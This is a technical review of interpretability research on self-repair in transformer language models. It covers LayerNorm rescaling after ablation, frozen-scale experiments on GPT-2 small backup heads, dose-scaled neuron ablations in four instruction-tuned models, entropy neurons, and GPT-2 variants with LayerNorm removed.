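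The score's use of subtraction may also explain why rescaling disturbs the ranking. Suppose a shorter stream makes every head's effect 5 percent larger, which increases its squared size by about 10 percent. A head with a squared size of 0.06 then gains 0.006, but one with a squared size of 0.0006 gains only 0.00006. Heads that were already important would therefore move up the list without acting as backups. Dividing the two squared sizes instead of subtracting them would give both heads the same score. With ordinary LayerNorms, such a ratio reached an AUC of 0.984, about the same as subtraction with frozen scales. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and the ratio's advantage over subtraction was not statistically significant.

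### Why the lost 19 percent is not a share of the repair

The backups kept 81 percent of their growth, but this doesn't mean that rescaling accounts for the other 19 percent of self-repair, because the score is a squared quantity. If freezing made both effects in the "Mary" example 10 percent smaller, 0.18 and 0.36 instead of 0.2 and 0.4, the growth would fall by 19 percent, from 0.03 to 0.0243.

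The score also mostly measures something other than the logit difference. For each of the eight backups, less than 1 percent of the squared effect (0.2 percent on average) lies in the direction that separates the correct name from the repeated one. Freezing could therefore change the score a lot without changing the repair of the logit difference, or change the repair a lot without changing the score.

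It is unclear which of the two effects changed. The freeze applies both to runs that ablate a head in the intact model and to runs that also remove the name movers. In the first kind of run, fixing the scale can remove some self-repair and make the head's effect larger. Growth would then fall because this larger effect is subtracted, even if the backup mattered just as much without the name movers.

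Measuring repair would require the logit difference after removing the name movers in three runs: with ordinary LayerNorms, with only the final scale frozen, and with every scale frozen. Suppose these gave 2.29, 2.18 and 2.10. The final normalization would account for 0.11 logits of the repair and rescaled inputs for another 0.08, though freezing in a different order could divide the 0.19 differently. The experiment shows that rescaling doesn't create the backup signal, but the researchers report no logit differences for their frozen runs, so we can't tell how much of the 2.24 logits rescaling supplies.

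### The procedure in code

The following pseudocode freezes any set of LayerNorms for one prompt. `eps` is the small constant that LayerNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero.

```
# Intact run: save the statistics of every LayerNorm
for each LayerNorm L and each position p:
    x = residual stream entering L at position p
    saved_mean[L, p]  = mean(x)
    saved_scale[L, p] = sqrt(variance(x) + eps)
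clean_logits = output of this run

# Use this in place of LayerNorm in the frozen runs
function frozen_layernorm(L, p, x, full_freeze):
    if full_freeze:
        m = saved_mean[L, p]
    else:
        m = mean(x)
    return gain[L] * (x - m) / saved_scale[L, p] + bias[L]

# Check the code on the intact model
F = all LayerNorms        # or only the final one
test_logits = run(prompt, ablate = nothing, freeze = F)
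confirm that test_logits and clean_logits differ by less than 0.001

# Compare the ablated runs
ordinary = run(prompt, ablate = chosen heads, freeze = nothing)
frozen   = run(prompt, ablate = chosen heads, freeze = F)
```

A frozen model with nothing ablated should behave exactly like the original. The researchers checked this, and their version reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

A scale freeze is usually better for studying rescaling. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it doesn't make one component's contribution depend on the size of another's. Freezing the mean also introduces a small error. If an ablation removes $C$, an ordinary LayerNorm recomputes the mean of what is left, but a full freeze still subtracts the old mean, so every entry of the normalized vector is off by the mean of $C$ divided by the scale. This offset may be why the full freeze did worse, though the gap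 between 0.978 and 0.983 is small.

With every scale frozen, later heads and MLP layers can still respond to the ablation, because their input no longer includes $C$ and their softmax and activation functions work as usual. The freeze only stops the ablation from changing how LayerNorm scales the rest of the residual stream.

### What a frozen run costs

After an ablation, a frozen LayerNorm scale no longer matches the residual stream it divides. Before the gain and bias, an unfrozen LayerNorm in GPT-2 small always produces a vector of length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. If an ablation shortens the stream by 5 percent and the scale stays at its clean value, the result has a length of about 26.3. No input to the intact model could produce that vector, so the next component was never trained on vectors like it.

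Freezing keeps the surviving contributions at their normal size, but it gives later components input vectors of abnormal length. This probably matters little when an ablation changes the scale by a few percent. It could matter much more when an ablation removes dozens of heads, because each component that receives an unusual input may add an unusual output to the residual stream, while the saved scales stay the same.

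The gradient-based "Layernorm Freeze" avoids this problem because the model itself runs normally, but it only estimates what an ablation would do.

The saved scales must also come from the same prompt and position. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) tried replacing them with constants averaged over a few prompts, since the scale varies little between runs except at the first token and at the tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text. Fixing all the LayerNorms at once damaged the model beyond repair. Its loss either stopped being a valid number or stayed far above 20, whereas uniform guessing over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives about 10.8. The model recovered only when the constants replaced the scales gradually, with fine-tuning along the way.

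### Choosing an ablation

Rushing and Nanda recommend controlling how far an intervention moves a model away from its normal states. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm, and mention path patching as another option.

The results for GPT-2 small support the advice about zero ablation. With ordinary LayerNorms, the AUC for finding the backups was 0.941 with zero ablation, 0.974 with mean ablation, 0.961 with resample ablation, and 0.963 when each head's output was replaced with random values that had the same mean and spread. Switching from zero to mean ablation, without freezing the scales, gave most of the improvement that freezing them did. Smaller changes in scale may explain some of this. But mean ablation also keeps the constant part of a head's output, which later components may rely on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

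Path patching can disturb fewer LayerNorms because it changes only the inputs to selected later components. The scale can still change at the LayerNorms it reaches, unless the experimenter freezes them.

It is safer to run the ablation both ways, because an ordinary run lets the scales change and a frozen run gives later components inputs of the wrong length. The growth score ranks the backups highly in both, so neither problem alone can explain the ranking. The researchers also applied conditional co-ablation to eight models from other families, including Llama 3.1 8B, but they report frozen runs only for GPT-2 small.

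An experimenter can also stay closer to normal operation by removing only part of a head's output. When the researchers reduced the name movers' outputs by 25 percent, the norm of the backups' outputs rose by 3.8 percent. It rose by 7.7 percent with a 50 percent reduction and by 15 percent with full removal. The backups' response therefore doesn't depend on deleting a head, and an experimenter can measure it with a much smaller change to the stream.

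## True-or-false judgments in four instruction-tuned models: a test that finds little rescaling

Changing a component's output in steps shows whether later components respond gradually or only once the output is gone. Ahmad and colleagues based their whole study on this method and concluded that apparent self-repair is mostly something the intact model was already doing. They also found that the final normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the changes they audited.

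Four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, judged factual statements as true or false. Each true statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The analysis kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. The score, called the verdict margin, is the average logit of the right answer's tokens (for a true statement, "True", "true" and similar forms) minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

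One or two "core" neurons in each of the four models account for 53 to 57 percent of this margin. When the researchers gave Llama's one core neuron the activation it has on the partner statement, the combined margin on the two statements fell from 7.78 logits to 3.67. In each of the other models, the same swap on two neurons removed a similar share.

### Measuring an ablation as a dose

Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. The researchers set the neuron to

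$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. At 0 the neuron sits at the midpoint and no longer indicates which of the two statements the model is reading. The researchers also tried −3, −5 and −7, which move the activation two, three and four times as far as a full swap (×2, ×3 and ×4 below).

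Ordinary ablations also produce doses on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2. Zero ablation is then a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond a full swap. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be large when the two activations are nearly equal, with a magnitude of up to 5.1 in these models.

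### Opposition in the intact model

The researchers then measured how 81 later directions responded. Most are single neurons, and the rest are parts of the output of an attention head or MLP layer. The researchers used only the weights to choose directions that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake".

To find a direction's contribution at some dose, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This is a total effect, so it includes whatever later components do with the change. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and 1, they describe the contribution of direction $r$ with a straight line, which they call an affine law:

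$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the signal affects the verdict through that direction. The paper calls a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral is a counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r$ of −0.39 and $\gamma_r$ of −0.40. According to the line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 logits in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core is at its midpoint, and by almost nothing after a full swap. The neuron opposes the core's signal in proportion to its strength, so it opposes less when the signal is weaker. Someone who compared only the intact model with the midpoint would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 logits and might call this repair. Anti-erasure neurons and copy suppression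 fit the same description. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this description covers self-repair in general, whereas Rushing and Nanda had doubted that a single mechanism could.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers say that these 68 follow the law, but a nonzero slope doesn't show that the response is a straight line. To check that, they fitted lines to three doses and then ran two more, ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at the two new doses, depending on the model. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the squared error, so the response is smooth and close to straight but not exactly linear, and it usually levels off beyond a full swap.

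The gradual response counts against the idea that these directions stay inactive until the core fails. So does the finding that directions whose input weights align more closely with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The same main counterweights also respond in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning didn't create the response.

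The word "counterweight" can mislead because a direction needs only a negative slope to qualify. One direction in a layer-22 attention head of Mistral supports the verdict by about 0.22 logits in the intact model and by 0.30 with the core at its midpoint. It counts as a counterweight, but one could equally say it helps more when the core is weakened. The same ambiguity affects the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, which together favor the correct name even before an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten later heads in that model on the IOI task. Seven met their criteria, all with negative slopes, and five of those were backup name movers. The steepest slope among the five was −0.13, compared with −0.89 for the copy-suppression head L10H7.

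A backup could also be dormant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* argues that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that barely responds to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would be an exception to their account, and their results don't rule this out. The claim that ablation recruits nothing new is therefore well supported for many of the directions they selected, but not established for self-repair in general.

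### What rescaling would predict

The researchers define "recruitment" as the change in a direction's contribution between two runs. A change in the final normalization scale could therefore produce recruitment even if the model used every direction exactly as before.

To test this objection, they recorded the root-mean-square of the final stream at the answer position. They define the gain as its value in the clean run divided by its value in the intervened run, which is the scale ratio $S/S'$. If nothing but the scale changed, a direction's contribution would go from $E_r$ to $(S/S')\,E_r$, and the change would be

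$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)E_r$$

Rescaling would produce different results from a real response because it can't change a contribution's sign. A shorter residual stream would make an opposing direction oppose more strongly, while a longer one could only bring its contribution closer to zero.

The researchers measured the ratio on 50 matched pairs each for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They didn't audit Mistral.

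| Model | Statements | Full swap (×1) | ×2 | ×3 | ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | True | 1.023 | 1.060 | 1.105 | 1.157 |
| Llama-3-8B | False | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | True | 0.997 | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.926 |
| Gemma-2-9B | False | 1.080 | 1.103 | 1.089 | 1.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | True | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.941 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | False | 1.024 | 1.033 | 1.017 | 0.985 |

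After a full swap, five of the six ratios are within 3 percent of 1. At larger doses, the stream on true statements gets steadily shorter in Llama but longer in Gemma and Qwen. In those two models, rescaling makes the responses to true statements look smaller than they are.

The strongest evidence against rescaling is that contributions change sign. Ahmad and colleagues audited one prominent counterweight per model. On true statements, the contribution of Gemma's counterweight went from −1.42 logits in the intact model to +1.22 at ×4, and Qwen's went from −2.86 to +4.08. Llama's also changed sign, but on a much smaller scale, from −0.04 to +0.17. The Llama and Gemma contributions had already changed sign after a full swap, so the effect doesn't depend on extreme doses.

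The size of the response doesn't follow the scale either. On false statements in Gemma, the ratio stays between 1.08 and 1.10 at every dose, while the counterweight's contribution rises from 0.61 to 2.73 logits.

### Where the 4.5 percent comes from

For each of the three neurons, the researchers multiplied the clean contribution by $S/S'-1$ and compared the result with the observed change. The table shows the values at ×4, in logits. A negative share means that rescaling predicts a change in the opposite direction to the observed one.

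| Neuron | Statements | Clean contribution | Observed change | Change predicted by rescaling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23 | True | −0.04 | 0.21 | −0.006 | −3% |
| Llama, layer 23 | False | −0.06 | 0.16 | −0.002 | −1% |
| Gemma, layer 38 | True | −1.42 | 2.64 | 0.105 | 4.0% |
| Gemma, layer 38 | False | −0.72 | 3.44 | −0.061 | −2% |
| Qwen, layer 27 | True | −2.86 | 6.94 | 0.315 | 4.5% |
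| Qwen, layer 27 | False | −2.88 | 7.53 | 0.043 | 0.6% |

The 4.5 percent is the largest share in their audit, and it comes from pushing Qwen's core neurons four times as far as a natural swap does. After an ordinary full swap, the largest share they report in the right direction is 0.6 percent.

These figures can be higher for other directions. The same formula gives about 12 percent for Qwen neuron 12848 in layer 24, on true statements at ×4. That neuron's opposition shrinks from 0.21 logits to 0.01, a much smaller change than those in the table.

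The formula also applies the scale ratio to the clean contribution, but the final normalization in the intervened run acts on the new contribution. Freezing the scale would divide that new contribution by the ratio. For the Llama neuron on true statements at ×4, this lowers the contribution from about 0.165 to 0.143 logits, so rescaling accounts for about 11 percent of the change, compared with −3 percent in the table. After a full swap, the same calculation gives no more than about 3 percent for any of the three neurons. Rescaling is a small part of the response by either method, especially at doses that natural statements can produce.

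### Reversing a signal instead of deleting it

A small effect is less surprising given that a swap can change the stream's length less than a deletion does. Suppose the core's output has length 1 and is at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 10. The whole stream then has a length of about 10.05, and deleting the output shortens it to 10. If the partner statement produces an equally long output in the opposite direction, a full swap leaves the length at about 10.05, so the final normalization divides by the same number as before.

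Larger doses can lengthen the stream. A full swap moves the output from 1 to −1, a shift of 2, so a ×4 dose moves it by 8, to −7. The stream's length becomes about 12.2 and the scale ratio falls to 0.82, which weakens every other contribution. The counterweights' outputs may lengthen the stream further as they respond.

If the core's output aligns with the rest of the stream, the lengthening starts only at a larger dose. Ahmad and colleagues think Gemma and Qwen reach that dose sooner than Llama because the intervention enlarges two neurons' outputs at once.

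The swap is therefore a mild test of an effect that is strongest under zero ablation. The researchers say their audit doesn't transfer to deletions, and they see no contradiction with the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found. The two results concern different interventions, models and tasks.

### One direction's response and the whole verdict

The audit also measures only the contributions of single later directions, which is narrower than self-repair as a whole. Rescaling multiplies the entire margin, so it can support the verdict even where it explains little of any one direction's response.

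In Gemma, rescaling restores part of the margin even though, by the audit's formula, it explains none of the audited counterweight neuron's response. On false statements, a full swap lowers the margin from about 5.2 logits to 2.80. The scale ratio is 1.080, so the margin at the clean scale would have been about 2.59, and the smaller divisor restored roughly 0.21 logits. This figure is approximate, partly because Gemma also compresses large logits after the unembedding. The counterweight neuron contributes 0.61 logits in the same run, only about three times as much.

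We can't express the 0.21 logits as a share of Gemma's self-repair, because the researchers don't report how much direct effect the core neurons lost. We therefore can't compare the 4.5 percent with the 30 percent from ordinary text or the 3 to 18 percent of total repair in the Pythia models on the IOI task.

The appendix doesn't establish how the later directions come to matter more. Their activations may change because their inputs have changed, or components after them may use their outputs differently. Ahmad and colleagues regard both as real computation by the model and leave separating them to future work. The normalizations inside the network, which the audit didn't measure, could still cause some of the activation changes.

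## Neurons that work through the normalization scale, and models without LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda treated rescaling as a side effect of ablation, but a few neurons in the last MLP layer act mainly by changing the normalization scale in the intact model. They have little direct effect on any logit, but they write a long vector into the residual stream, which raises the scale, shrinks every logit and lowers the model's confidence in its prediction.

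Researchers call these neurons entropy neurons or confidence neurons. The entropy of a prediction is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The neurons first attracted attention in GPT-2 because they have large output weights but barely favor any token over another. Training penalizes large weights, so the neurons presumably do something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what they do.

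### Lowering confidence without favoring a token

The unembedding in GPT-2 small responds strongly to some directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream and weakly to others. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions by the strength of this response and found that it dropped to almost zero around the 755th. A component can therefore write along the last dozen or so directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions.

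LayerNorm still includes this output when it computes the length of the stream. Suppose the clean scale is 10 and the two leading tokens have logits of 12 and 6, as in the earlier example. An entropy neuron's output has length 3 and is at right angles to the rest of the stream. Removing it would lower the scale to 9.54 and make every logit 4.8 percent larger. The gap between the two tokens would be 6.29 instead of 6, and the odds would be 539 to 1 instead of 403 to 1.

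This helps only when the model's leading token is wrong. Training aims to minimize the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the two tokens were the only candidates, the neuron would raise the loss from 0.0019 to 0.0025 when the leading token was correct, and lower it from 6.29 to 6.00 when the other token was correct. The neuron acts as a hedge because it raises the loss slightly on correct predictions and lowers it by more on confident mistakes.

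Stolfo and colleagues saw this pattern in neuron 2378 of the last layer of GPT-2 small. They capped its activation at its average value and compared the loss on individual tokens. With the cap, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

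The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where models become very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 small the same 100 tokens twice in a row, capping the neuron during the repetition reduced the entropy by up to 70 percent. In ordinary texts containing a repeated six-token phrase, the reduction was up to 20 percent.

### The same ablation with the scale live and frozen

To test whether these neurons work through the final normalization, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice, once letting LayerNorm recompute its scale and once holding the scale at its clean value. They averaged the absolute change in each token's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. In GPT-2 small, they compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones.

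For the random neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For the entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases only a small fraction was left. They expressed the share that depends on the normalization as

$$1-\frac{\text{average effect with the scale frozen}}{\text{average effect with the scale live}}$$

This share was about 80 percent for the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30 to 40 percent in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training, possibly including dropout, explain the gap. The unembedding of a Pythia-160M model trained with dropout responded less to its weakest directions than that of the version trained without it. This would let entropy neurons write more along those directions with little direct effect on the logits.

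These percentages are not shares of self-repair. They use the absolute values of the loss changes, so they can miss a reversal. If an ablation raised the loss by 0.01 when the scale was free to change and lowered it by 0.01 when the scale was frozen, the percentage would be zero, even though the normalization had reversed the effect.

Freezing the LayerNorm scale removes a distortion from the measurement when an experimenter ablates a name mover head. If the ablated component is an entropy neuron, however, freezing removes the effect the experimenter wants to measure, so the neuron looks nearly useless.

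The usual definition of self-repair also misdescribes these neurons. In the example above, the neuron has a direct effect of zero, and ablating it raises the leading token's logit from 12 to 12.58. The subtraction gives a self-repair of 0.58, although there was no loss to repair.

A change of scale after an ablation isn't enough to show that a component has this function, since ablating any head whose output aligns with the residual stream also changes the scale. The evidence for neuron 2378 is stronger because the neuron writes in directions that could have little effect except through the scale, responds to contexts in which the model is very confident, and reduces the loss when confident predictions are wrong.

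Two later studies complicate the search for such neurons in newer models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that the candidates in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons, whereas those in GPT-2 have larger ones. A neuron with small weights can lengthen the stream much only if its activation is large, so the Llama candidates need their own test with a frozen scale. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concluded that they don't explain the change in confidence. But neurons with similar weights could still be more active in one version than in the other.

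### When ablating a head quiets an entropy neuron

Entropy neurons also make it harder to separate rescaling from the downstream response. In GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 depends on induction heads, which continue repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues disabled one of these heads, L5H1, by forcing it to attend only to the first token, as many heads do when inactive. The neuron's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4.

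This should shorten the residual stream and raise the logits that the model had been suppressing. If L5H1 had been raising the correct token's logit, the neuron's response would offset part of the drop in that logit. This is a real response by a later component, but the remainder method and scale freezing would both count it as rescaling.

Stolfo and colleagues didn't measure how much of the logit this response restores. An experimenter could find out by ablating the head twice, once normally and once with the entropy neurons held at their clean outputs, and comparing the final scales. A large difference would mean that part of the published rescaling terms comes from neurons reacting to the ablation.

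The Pythia-160M results for last-layer heads avoid this problem, but the results for GPT-2 small may not. In GPT-2 small, the last-layer head L11H8 contributes strongly to the input of five of the six entropy neurons, so ablating it could change the scale both by removing the head's output and by changing the output of those neurons.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Another way to test the role of normalization is to study a model without any. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such versions of all four GPT-2 models. They replaced each LayerNorm with an operation that still subtracts the mean and applies the learned gain and bias, but divides by a fixed number:

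$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(r)_j = g_j\,\frac{r_j-\mu}{\bar\sigma}+b_j$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the average scale over many tokens at the moment of replacement. It stays the same for every later text, so ablating a component can't change it.

To avoid ruining the model, Baroni and colleagues replaced the LayerNorms one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLP layers. They then split each attention LayerNorm in two, replacing first the part that feeds the queries and keys and later the part that feeds the values, the information a head copies. They replaced the final LayerNorm last. In GPT-2 small, they made 37 replacements between steps 20 and 104 and continued fine-tuning to step 300, using about 157 million tokens in total. They also penalized differences in the scale of the final residual stream across positions, which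 made the process more stable.

As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms in place. The table gives the average loss on held-out OpenWebText pages. The last two columns give how much higher the LayerNorm-free model's loss is than the control's, on OpenWebText and on a part of The Pile that excludes tokens absent from OpenWebText.

| Model | Original | Control | LayerNorm-free | Extra loss, OpenWebText | Extra loss, filtered Pile |
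|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Removing LayerNorm raises the loss slightly, and longer fine-tuning doesn't eliminate the increase. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* estimates that a loss difference of 0.05 in GPT-2 small is about the same as the effect of shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

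On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although its median loss was almost normal. Three of the 10,000 texts caused the difference. They contain tabs or other characters that the fine-tuning data lacked, and the loss on some tokens exceeded a million. Without LayerNorm, nothing limits the length of the vector that enters the unembedding, so an abnormally long residual stream vector produces abnormally large logits.

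Removing the final normalization causes a related problem in training. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, proved that without it, slightly lengthening the residual stream along its own direction reduces the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, because all the gaps between logits grow. Training therefore pushes the logits up. In small models trained on simple stories, the logits grew rapidly after the researchers removed the final normalization, unless a penalty kept the stream near a target length. With the penalty, removing all the normalizations raised the validation loss by about 0.8 to 1.8 percent, and removing all but the final one raised it by about 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

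### How accurate direct logit attribution is

Direct logit attribution reads a component's contribution to a logit at the clean scale, which gives the direct effect as Rushing and Nanda define it. Baroni and colleagues compared it with what happens when they subtract a head's output from the final stream and let LayerNorm recompute its scale. (They call this second quantity the direct effect, while Stolfo and colleagues use the term for the frozen-scale version.)

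The difference between the two is the rescaling term for a zero ablation with all later components held fixed, so their test of direct logit attribution also measures rescaling. They ran it on every attention head of GPT-2 small, using the correct token's logit in 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile, and divided the average absolute difference by the average absolute drop. The ratio was 49 percent (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 66 percent), compared with 58 percent (39 to 75 percent) for the fine-tuned control.

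In the LayerNorm-free model, the error was zero. The two calculations are the same once the divisor is constant, so this result mainly confirms that the code works. The control shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the error.

The 49 percent isn't directly comparable to Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. It comes from zero ablation and covers all heads, including early ones with little direct effect. It also counts rescaling that adds to the loss in the same way as rescaling that reduces it. The percentage also depends on the denominator. In the earlier worked example, the rescaling term is 47 percent of the direct effect but 89 percent of the drop in the logit. Baroni and colleagues' formula also doesn't center the logits, so the error may include a shift common to all tokens.

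Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of replacing activations, was no more accurate in the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 small than in the control on 480 IOI prompts. The test replaced the whole residual stream before each layer, a case where these estimates are known to be poor. Other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax, probably cause most of the error there.

### What happens to the confidence neurons

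The LayerNorm-free models also directly test the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed. If entropy neurons act only by changing the final scale, they should have no effect in a model whose scale is fixed. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 medium, the control and the LayerNorm-free version. Mean-ablating all three in the original reduced the entropy by over 3 percent and changed the loss by only about 0.1 percent. In the LayerNorm-free model, ablating them changed neither, even though they still write to the same weak directions.

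The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 medium is also more confident than the original (average entropy 2.53, down from 2.86), and its confidence predicts its accuracy less well. Losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the damage. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free model, but a loss difference of about 0.06 remained. In GPT-2 XL, however, the LayerNorm-free model is slightly less confident than the control.

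In the original GPT-2 medium, freezing the final LayerNorm scale would hide most of what the confidence neurons do, even though removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning raises the loss only slightly. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* suggests that freezing the scale during analysis probably hides no important behavior, because the model does almost as well without LayerNorm. The confidence neuron results count against this inference, since a fine-tuned model can do without a mechanism that the original model uses.

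### Self-repair with a fixed scale

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of self-repair in LayerNorm-free models. Baroni and colleagues didn't make one, and Ahmad and colleagues mention none in their 2026 summary of work on self-repair. The experiment would be simple. The rescaling term is zero by construction, so later components would have to account for all of the self-repair. Those components also couldn't be reacting to a changed scale in their inputs, because all the earlier divisors are fixed too.

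Some self-repair would probably remain in a model without LayerNorm. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads of GPT-2 small still stood out with every LayerNorm scale frozen, and copy suppression doesn't seem to require a changing scale. But the amount might not match the downstream response in the original model, because the fine-tuning used to remove LayerNorm also changes the components. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream at the first token normally reaches a length of about 3,600, but in the LayerNorm-free version it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that direct at least 30 percent of their attention to the first token falls from 55 to 45 percent.

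Direct effects also mean something different in a model without LayerNorm. The divisor is fixed, so the part of a head's output that points along the final residual stream no longer cancels out. That part makes the model more confident, and removing it hurts performance. A head with the same output could therefore matter more than it would in a model with LayerNorm.

To separate some of these influences, one could ablate the same heads in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the LayerNorm-free version, and compare the downstream responses at a fixed final scale. A difference between the original and the control would come from fine-tuning, while a further difference in the LayerNorm-free version would come from removing LayerNorm and adapting to its absence. Models with only the final normalization left, like those Kanavalau and colleagues trained, would add a useful fourth case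 because their final scale can still change after an ablation, but no later component receives a rescaled input.
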